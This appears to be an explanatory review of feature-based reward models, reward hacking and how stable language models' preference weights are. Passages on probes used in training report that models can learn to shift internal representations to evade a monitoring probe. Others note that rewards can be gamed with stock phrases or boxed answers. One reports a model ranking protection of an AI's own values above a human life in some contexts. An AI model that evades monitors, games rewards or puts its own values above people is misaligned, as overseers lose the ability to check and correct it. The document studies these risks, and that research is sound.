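Most of the 19 ratings also rose with verbosity, so almost any mix of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the correlation with verbosity vanished on one reference dataset. This crude fix can also remove credit for the extra detail that makes some long answers better. Still, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. An ordinary reward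 model built on the same Llama-3 8B network scored 83.6.

Ratings on 19 attributes are expensive to collect, and someone has to choose the attributes. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems in SARM, their reward model based on a sparse autoencoder, which needs only comparisons. They build it in five steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a language model. They use only the last token of each sentence, where they expect the activation to reflect the sentence as a whole.
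2. They discard the layers above the middle one and attach the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns an activation into feature strengths.
3. They freeze the encoder and give each feature a weight.
4. They fit the weights to 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule, and retrain the layers below the encoder at the same time.
5. They run the finished model on other answers and ask GPT-4o to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

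The reward for an answer is then

r = z1·w1 + z2·w2 + ... + zM·wM

where zi is the strength of feature i at the answer's last token. This is the weighted-feature format with z in place of φ.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the largest SARM scored 73.6 with 4.3 billion parameters. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. So a reward model can use a list of learned features without losing accuracy. The autoencoder's training helps, because SARM's score fell to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

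### What SARM's weights and labels mean

These scores don't show whether the features mean what their names suggest. Almost three quarters of the gain over the random layer came from two of the benchmark's six categories, and the random layer did slightly better on maths. List length made little difference in a smaller SARM, where lists between 8 and 32 times as long as the activation all scored between 62.5 and 63.9. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish between lists that divide the same network into different features.

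Individual weights are also hard to interpret. The feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.0008, and "harmful actions and advice" has −0.0009. How much these weights matter depends on how strongly the features activate. In the version with 65,536 features, 192 can be active at once, and if they contribute about equally, each supplies about half a percent of the total reward. Explaining why one answer scored higher than another could mean going through up to 384 features, 192 for each answer.

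The size of the weights may depend more on the length of training than on people's preferences. Going through 80,000 comparisons three times in batches of 512 takes about 470 steps, and the learning rate was 0.000004. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. If Zhang and colleagues used Adam and the weights started near zero, no weight could have moved much beyond 0.002. A weight would then mostly reflect how consistently a feature appeared in the preferred answers, and two features that people care about to very different degrees could end up with similar weights.

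Some labels only loosely describe what their features respond to. The "ethical considerations" feature, with a weight of +0.0007, responds to a warning about sending sensitive information by email and to a suggestion to discuss equality and respect. It also responds to an ordinary closing line telling the user to "feel free to ask" further questions, so a language model trained on this reward could get a slightly higher reward by ending every answer that way. The "derogatory and offensive" feature responds to a fairly harmless joke about tourists in a bar. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder without labels doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

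Even with the encoder frozen, the texts that activate a feature can change during training, because the layers below the encoder are still changing. Each feature still corresponds to the same direction in the activations, but different texts can produce activity in that direction. For example, a feature might respond only to apologies before training on comparisons. If people preferred careful refusals, training could alter the lower layers so that refusals activated this feature too, and its weight would then apply to both. GPT-4o named the features after training, so the names may be accurate for the reward model but no longer describe concepts of the original language model. One could check this by comparing the texts that activate each feature before and after training.

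Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight has the intended effect. They took the feature most associated with preferred answers in a safety dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant c. This changes the reward of a text by (c − 1)·w·z. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts went up, and rewards for everything else, including bad answers to the same prompts, barely changed.

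The formula guarantees that a text without the feature keeps its reward, so the experiment's finding is that the feature was active on safe answers and rarely elsewhere. This lets a developer adjust a reward model without collecting new comparisons. However, the experiment didn't train a language model on the adjusted reward, so it doesn't show that such a model would be safer.

### When a feature tracks something else

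Features can reveal real patterns in comparisons even when their labels are imperfect. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, then trained an autoencoder on the activations of one of them. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how differently each responded to preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and 32 received the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

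Shi and colleagues used these 32 features to score every comparison. For each answer, they added up the strengths of the safe features and subtracted those of the unsafe ones, which is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1. They then divided this sum by the answer's length. The comparison's score was the difference between the results for the preferred and rejected answers.

When the researchers reversed the labels on the 5% of comparisons with the highest scores and trained a new reward model, the safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score on ordinary chat rose slightly. Reversing a random 5% had almost no effect on safety. Removing the 4% with the lowest scores raised the safety score to 94.2. Evidently, the features could be used to find the comparisons from which the model learned about safety.

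Shi and colleagues' top-ranked feature shows the danger of setting a feature's weight from its label alone. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score was positive, which in their formula means it was more active in the preferred answers. The feature may respond to harm as a topic, which refusals also mention. A developer who read only the label would give it a negative weight and could end up penalising refusals.

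A developer can also start from a concept and measure how much weight an existing reward model gives it. If the reward is a weighted sum of the last activation, the implied weight of any direction is how much one step in that direction changes the reward. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured these weights for six concepts in Skywork's reward model and in ArmoRM. In Skywork's model, a step towards "agreement" raised the reward by 1.00, "verbosity" by 0.91 and "hedging", the lowest of the six, by 0.71. The effects in ArmoRM were at most about a hundredth of this size, but the typical gap between its scores for two answers was similarly small.

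These numbers are probably less specific than weights in a list of values. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both raised Skywork's reward. Agreement had the largest effect, although Skywork strongly penalised sycophantic answers in a separate test of only two pairs of answers. The six directions may share a component that affects the reward, such as a general difference between the kinds of text Nadaf used to find them.

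The measured effects also add little information beyond the cosine between each concept's direction and the reward's weights, which measures how closely the two line up. For all six concepts, the effect is between 2.8 and 3.0 times this cosine. Adding a direction just before the final weighted sum would produce this pattern by arithmetic alone.

Nadaf divided the reward into contributions from 64 parts of the network, then swapped each part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. His main result, from six tests that each used one pair of answers, is that a part's contribution was a poor guide to the effect of swapping its activity. In one example from Skywork, the neurons in the last layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping their activity barely changed the reward. Swapping the activity of the first layer's neurons changed it by 30.3 points.

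This is less surprising than it sounds, since everything later in the network depends on the first layer, but it limits what SARM's formula shows. The terms zi·wi correctly show how an answer's reward adds up, but not how the reward would change if someone altered the computation behind one feature, because that computation may feed many others.

Features can also separate good answers from bad ones for an unintended reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 pieces of written reasoning from reinforcement learning, half with high rewards and half with low ones. They trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these texts. A selected subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly, scoring 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is heavy overlap. This separation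 alone doesn't show that the features represent good reasoning.

However, 99% of the high-reward texts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others, and the typical high-reward text was more than twice as long. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a high-reward text above a low-reward one about 70% of the time, though this figure was imprecise. A classifier based on words and phrases reached 75% on new texts. An existing autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, had no features that separated the groups. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the separation mostly reflected whether a solution was finished.

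A positive weight on one of these features could therefore reward a model for putting any answer in a box. As with correctness and textbook citations, the remedy is to include cases that separate the two properties, in this case finished solutions that are wrong and unfinished ones whose reasoning is sound. The same confusion may affect *SparseRM* (2025), another reward model built on autoencoder features. Of its ten most prominent features for truthfulness, four concern whether statements are correct, but one is labelled "concluding or summarizing statements".

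### Short lists and weights for each person

A much shorter list can account for a large part of people's choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven datasets of comparisons between two answers. They turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that summarises a text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained an autoencoder with only 32 features on these differences, with about four features active per comparison. They used a language model to name the features and fitted a weight to each, controlling for answer length.

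On average, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did. There was also some evidence that the features' names were right. In one dataset, people had written down why they preferred an answer, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write values as a short list, but the study left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. The remaining third of the signal could also contain something important, and omitting a single attribute can be enough to make optimisation go badly wrong.

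The weights differed sharply between datasets. In votes from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harm, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, while people in two other datasets disliked them. Finer features might remove some of this conflict by distinguishing annoying refusals of harmless requests from appropriate refusals of dangerous ones. Otherwise, a single list of weights fitted to all seven datasets would average these differences and might not describe anyone's values.

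Researchers can also use the list to repair data. When Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful comparisons in the LMArena data, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance. Their features describe what people reward, but they come from a separate embedding model and so may not match the concepts of the system trained on the data.

Another approach is to share the features and give each person their own weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for person h as

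r_h(x) = w_h1·φ1(x) + w_h2·φ2(x) + ... + w_hn·φn(x)

One method first learns the features from many people's comparisons, along with each person's weights. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data.

To test this, they created simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Their model wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. After seeing 10 comparisons from a new person, it predicted that person's other choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

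Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model didn't help either, because the model may lack features for the qualities people disagree about. If half of a population likes long answers and half dislikes them, length has no effect on the average preference, so a reward model trained on the average may not learn to represent length. Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the prediction error that shrinks towards zero as more people take part. With a fixed number of people, the bound stops shrinking no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

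The artificial people's values were weighted sums, which favours the method. When Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

Even accurate personal weights don't reveal what a person values unless someone can interpret the features. Suppose someone gives correctness a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, but the model has learned the features "correctness plus brevity" and "correctness minus brevity". Weights of 2 and 1 on these give the same rewards, because 2(c + b) + 1(c − b) = 3c + b. Comparisons therefore fit both descriptions equally well. A developer who wants a readable profile has to choose features with clear meanings, which Barreto and colleagues' training doesn't require.

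### Training a model with its own features

The reward models described so far learn from comparisons between answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with rewards based on probe readings of the original model's activations. They wanted it to make fewer false factual claims (hallucinations).

One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must choose to keep, retract or correct it, and write a response. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

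During training, the probes never read the activations of the model being trained. Its text goes through a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes read the activations there. The reward multiplies three numbers:

reward = legibility × relevance to the topic × probe's score

The original model judges the first two by reading the text. Both are needed because the probe's score depends only on whether the response resolves the error. A model trained on that score alone could sacrifice readability or any other attribute the score leaves out.

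Multiplying the scores limits how far a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose an almost unreadable response gets 0.1 for legibility and 1 for each of the other two scores, while a second response gets 0.6 for all three. Adding the scores gives 2.1 and 1.8, so the first response ranks higher. Multiplying them gives 0.1 and 0.216, so the second ranks higher. A product can still fit the weighted-feature format, because ranking responses by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. But reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and when outcomes are uncertain, averaging the products can give a different ranking from averaging the sums of logarithms.

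The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
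| Retractions and corrections resolve the errors they address | 13 |

Only the first part shows a change in how the model writes on its own. Much of the rest doesn't depend on training the model. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 30% when probes were used to find its errors and its corrections were inserted into the text. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't just become evasive.

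The method's clearest advantage is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much per rewarded response.

The probes also used information that the model couldn't report well. Using the probes to choose among 256 corrections from the original model resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than using Gemma's ratings of its own corrections from 1 to 10. This supports reading a feature directly instead of asking a model about it. But Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

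### Whether features survive optimisation

A feature that works on ordinary text can fail when a model is rewarded for raising the feature's reading. Choosing the best of several answers puts mild pressure of this kind on the feature. The advantage of Barreto and colleagues' model over an ordinary reward model kept growing up to 40 candidates, and Prasad and colleagues' results kept improving up to 256.

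As with the imitation diamond, a search this small can easily miss a rare answer that wrongly activates a feature. Reinforcement learning applies more optimization pressure, because each time the model produces such an answer, the update makes similar answers more likely. Answers that were too rare to notice at first can therefore become the model's usual behaviour.

Training can raise a feature's reading in two ways without improving the property the feature is supposed to track. The model can write text that gets a high reading but lacks the property. If the reading comes from the activations of the model being trained, the model can also change how it represents the text. Taking the reading from a frozen copy of the model prevents the second, since the trained model can affect the copy's activations only through the text it writes.

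Prasad and colleagues tested their probes on the trained model's own activations after 360 steps. Selecting corrections with those readings worked about as well as using readings from the frozen copy, so the probes could still detect the features, at least in the single run they tested. They conclude that learning to fix errors was easier for the model than evading the probes, but say further optimisation could change this.

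*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), however, found that models can learn to shift their internal states to evade a probe when its penalty is part of the reward. It also found that the probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will keep working during training.

The outcome seems to depend partly on how the probe is used in training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had the small model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of thousands of toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and they trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. It fell to 11% when an ordinary text classifier picked the replies instead, though the same classifier also measured the result.

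They then tested how well probes could still detect toxicity. The figures below give the chance that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What picked the replies | Probe used in training | Other probes from before training | New probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
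| Ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the probe's choices preserved the feature better than training on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had to keep representing toxicity to prefer replies the probe rated less toxic. They ran each version once and tested it on 100 prompts, so the differences between the figures are uncertain. Toxicity is also usually visible in the text, whereas developers would most like to use probes for properties that may not be, such as dishonesty.

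In a second experiment, the training algorithm could adjust the model's activations directly to lower the probe's score while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. The model's replies were toxic 35% of the time, compared with 38% without the probe. The probe used in training became somewhat less accurate, but new probes detected toxicity about as well as they did in the model trained without a probe. The model still represented toxicity, but training had partly moved the representation away from the old probe.

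When this happens, developers can train a new probe, but they also have to check the weight applied to its reading. Suppose a typical flattering answer read 0.5 on the old probe and reads 0.8 on the new one. Keeping a weight of −2 would increase the penalty from 1 point to 1.6, even though nobody had decided that flattery matters more. A weight of −1.25 restores the original penalty for that answer. If the two probes give high readings to different answers, no change of weight will make them equivalent.

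## Tests of whether language models' choices follow stable weights

A reward model's weights describe what its developers reward, but a language model trained on that reward may value something else. Researchers can look for the language model's own weights by offering it many pairs of options and finding the weights that best explain its choices.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes described in short sentences, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They had 500 outcomes and showed each pair they tested 20 times, ten times in each order. They then gave each outcome x a utility μ(x), for how much the model favours it, and a spread σ(x), for how much its choices vary:

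P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 76% of the time.

The utilities predicted GPT-4o's usual choice in 92.0% of the pairs the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with the models' general ability. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%.

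Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations. The probe did little better than chance in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but was almost as accurate as the fitted utilities in one with 70 billion. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, which is some evidence that the sizes of the utilities are meaningful, not just their order.

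A model can have coherent utilities for outcomes without giving each property a constant weight. Suppose its utilities for four answers are 3 for a correct one, 1 for a correct and flattering one, 0 for one that is neither, and −2 for one that is only flattering. Flattery lowers the utility by 2 whether or not the answer is correct, as a constant weight requires. If the last utility were −5, the model would rank the answers in the same order and its preferences would be just as coherent, but flattery would lower the utility of a correct answer by 2 and that of a wrong answer by 5.

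A test for stable weights needs options that combine the same properties in different ways. Researchers can fit weights to some of the combinations and check whether they predict choices among the rest. The outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues range from receiving a parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and they share too few properties for this test.

### Implanting weights and asking for them

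In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up 100 agents whose weights they knew, each with one type of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's options differed in the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers assigned each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights.

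The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted weights to these choices. The fitted weights correlated with the implanted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. So the models had learned something close to the weights and could apply them to options they hadn't seen. But each set of weights applied to one character making one kind of purchase, so the experiment doesn't show that a model uses the same weights across contexts.

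In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making these decisions and to report how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have matched the weights this well through common sense alone, because a random weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. Reports from the original models, which hadn't learned the agents' choices, barely correlated with the same weights (0.10 and −0.01).

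Training made the reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result the researchers cite for people, about 0.80. A correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained.

Training also improved the models' reports of weights that nobody had implanted. For 100 new agents, the models had to rely on their existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on the first agents' weights raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These weights weren't random, though, so a model could have guessed some of them from what such a person would plausibly want.

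Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models' reports came from introspection. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to report those weights through a process independent of the one that makes the choices. If so, later training could change the choices without changing the reports.

### Weights in ordinary choices

Economists have long estimated weights from people's choices between products. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, adapted a study of hotel guests in Hong Kong. They had language models make 240 choices between two rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms varied in price and six other attributes, including the view and club access. The amount a model would pay for an attribute is the attribute's weight divided by the size of the weight on one dollar of price.

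Gemini-3.1-Pro would pay HK$849 a night for club access, GPT-4o HK$1,349 and Llama 3.3 70B HK$1,874, compared with HK$437 for the human guests. All three would pay less than the guests for a harbour view. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the weights scored 0.92 for Gemini's choices, 0.80 for GPT-4o's and 0.63 for Llama's. Reusens and colleagues didn't set aside any choices for testing, so these scores don't measure how well the weights predict new ones. Several smaller models tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered.

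Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, tested fitted weights on new combinations of features. They asked five models to choose between numbers, baby names or fictional cities, and fitted weights to features such as length, starting with a vowel and being a prime number. Many of these features occur together. For example, a larger number tends to have a larger sum of digits. The researchers therefore also built pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible in the others. The original weights predicted the models' choices between these pairs well, with correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, and average errors of about 5 and 8 percentage points.

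Other models seem to follow a strict order of priority. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described patients as young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or in remission from cancer. Two DeepSeek models always gave the kidney to the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. A strict order doesn't determine the weights, since 4, 2 and 1 would produce the same order as 100, 10 and 1. Inconsistent choices could narrow down the weights, but in a related experiment the models went against their usual choice in at most 6% of their answers, compared with 17% for people.

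*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. Price had a large effect when two products had the same rating and a smaller one when their ratings differed. Constant weights predict a similar pattern, so this need not mean that the models use price mainly to break ties. Suppose being cheaper adds 1 point to a product's lead over the other and being more expensive subtracts 1. With equal ratings, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the product a 73% chance of being chosen if it is cheaper and 27% if it is more expensive. If a better rating adds another 3 points to its lead, the chances are 98% and 88%. The same weight on price therefore changes the chance by 46 percentage points when the ratings are equal and by 10 when they differ.

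Narrowing the difference in ratings would help separate these explanations. If price only breaks ties, it should have no effect until the ratings are equal or the model can't distinguish them, whereas if the weights are constant, price's effect should return gradually as the difference narrows.

### Rewording, order and context

Fitted weights are much less useful if they change whenever someone rephrases the question. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) studied nine models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found, somewhat reassuringly, that the results depended more on the model than on the wording.

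The order of the options often affects a model's choices more than the wording does. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that paraphrasing left most results unchanged, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), training appeared to shift a model's values in one direction, but reversing the order of the options usually reversed the apparent shift.

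A constant preference for the first option is a minor problem, because position can have its own weight, and showing each pair in both orders balances it out. A change in the other weights when the order changes is more serious. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms, the amount GPT-4o would pay for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and the amount for Llama fell from HK$511 to HK$193. GPT-4o's figure for club access changed by only about 9%, so the larger weights seem more reliable, at least for GPT-4o.

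Blumer and colleagues used 50 wordings of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" When they asked which name the model would "put first", it usually chose the one that came first in the alphabet, which is reasonable if the question is about order rather than preference. The effects of other wordings were harder to explain. In a test with numbers, only 0.2% of choices conflicted with the best-fitting single ranking when the question used "put first", but a third did when it asked which number the model would "personally fancy".

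Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to stable utilities in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They repeated a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with five models and 50 outcomes. They had the models choose both when asked the bare question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

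The tradeoffs changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in the context with the highest estimate as in the one with the lowest, though noise alone would produce some difference between the extremes of five estimates. Between two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

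### Unstable weights or shifting salience

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's utilities are specific to the context in which someone measures them. If the exchange rate between money and lives nearly doubles from one context to another, no single pair of weights can describe the model's choices in both. A developer who measured the weights in one context would have little assurance that they hold in another.

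One reply, suggested by Dietrich and List's account of salience, is that the weights may stay the same while the context changes which properties count. Blumer and colleagues' results offer some support, since the factors mentioned in a model's written reasoning varied with the wording of the question. But written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a choice.

The simplest form of the reply, that salience only switches properties on and off, can also be tested. If it is right, a property should have either its usual weight or none, so its weight should never change sign. The ratio between the weights of two properties that are both switched on should also stay the same. Blumer and colleagues found that some preferences changed direction with the wording. This counts against the simple version unless another property that tends to occur with the measured one had become salient.

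Intermediate weights are harder to interpret. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the club, the amount the models would pay for it fell by about half. The club might have been salient in only half of the choices, or its weight might have halved in all of them. Varying the price could distinguish between the two. Suppose the club is worth either 4 points in half of the choices and nothing in the rest, or 2 points in every choice. If the rooms have equal prices, the model picks the one with the club 74% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. If the other room has a lower price, and the difference is worth 4 points, the model picks the room with the club 26% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

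The shorter description also left out the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, so the model may have expected less from the club. That would be a change in belief, as when someone decides to carry an umbrella after learning that it is raining. Changes in what a model knows about the user can have a similar effect. The table shows what Gemini-3.1-Pro would pay per night before and after Reusens and colleagues told it that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying and wanted the stay to be comfortable.

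| Attribute | No information (HK$) | Business trip (HK$) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable booking | 439 | 11,609 | 26 times |
| Harbour view | 264 | 17,106 | 65 times |
| Each higher floor | 10.65 | 994 | 93 times |
| Club access | 849 | 92,562 | 109 times |
| Better minibar | 165 | 19,057 | 115 times |
| Guest smartphone | 128 | 16,840 | 131 times |

If only the weight on price had fallen, every amount would have risen by the same factor. The amount for refundable bookings rose least, which makes sense because a refund matters less to a traveller who isn't paying. Estimation error may explain some of the other differences. The model could have valued giving users what they want throughout, while its beliefs about this user changed. A similar explanation could also fit Trhlik and colleagues' results, which don't show whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses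 about what the user expected.

To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the same choices in several contexts, stating the user's wishes and the consequences of each option. They could measure salience separately from the choices by training a probe for each property, checking that it works in every context, and recording how active the property is when the model chooses. If the old weights and the new probe readings predict choices in a new context, the weights are probably stable. If a property is just as active as before but affects the choice differently, and the model's beliefs haven't changed, the property's weight has changed. Researchers could also activate an inactive property and see whether its old effect returns.

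*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* comes close to this but measures total value instead of separate properties. The researchers found a direction in the activations whose readings correlated with a model's utilities for new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When they told a model that it loved cheese, the readings for tasks about cheese rose, as did the model's preference for them. In Gemma, readings were normally higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but telling the model to play an evil character reversed this. The model therefore seems to represent value in much the same way in both roles, even though it values different things. Researchers would also need readings for the separate properties to tell whether harm's weight changed sign or other properties became salient.

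### What choices leave open

Even perfectly stable weights wouldn't show whether a model values a property for its own sake. When Reusens and colleagues had Gemini choose rooms for a business traveller who had previously picked the most expensive ones, its weight on price became positive. They suggest that the model treated a high price as a sign of comfort. Offering it two identically described rooms at different prices would be a useful check, but it could still treat the higher price as a sign of a quieter or cleaner room. Similarly, a model that gives a kidney to the patient who drinks less may be weighing life expectancy or who deserves the organ. Researchers can state that both patients have the same life expectancy, but the model may not choose as if that were true, and no description can rule out everything else that drinking might indicate.

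Choices also can't show that the property an experimenter tests is one of the model's own concepts. Blumer and colleagues found that models favoured names that were common among babies born in 2020. The models may have been responding to how modern a name sounds, which would fit the choices about equally well.

A model may also use concepts that the experimenter hasn't listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the list of fictional cities, and the researchers noticed that it had grouped them by theme. In later choices it favoured ancient cities and places from the video game The Sims 4, and disfavoured names based on medieval trades. Weights on length, vowels and alphabetical order don't describe these preferences. Asking a model for its weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal such concepts either if the question covers only attributes the experimenter has listed.

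Changing a model's activations can provide evidence that observing its choices can't. In the study of personas, Gemma's chance of choosing the first of two tasks was about 99% when the value direction was added to that task and subtracted from the other, and about 1% when this was reversed. Researchers could do the same with a direction for "sounds modern", leaving the names unchanged. If the model's choices shifted towards the names with the added direction, and directions for birth statistics or vowels had no such effect, that would be good reason to think the model was using the concept of modernity.
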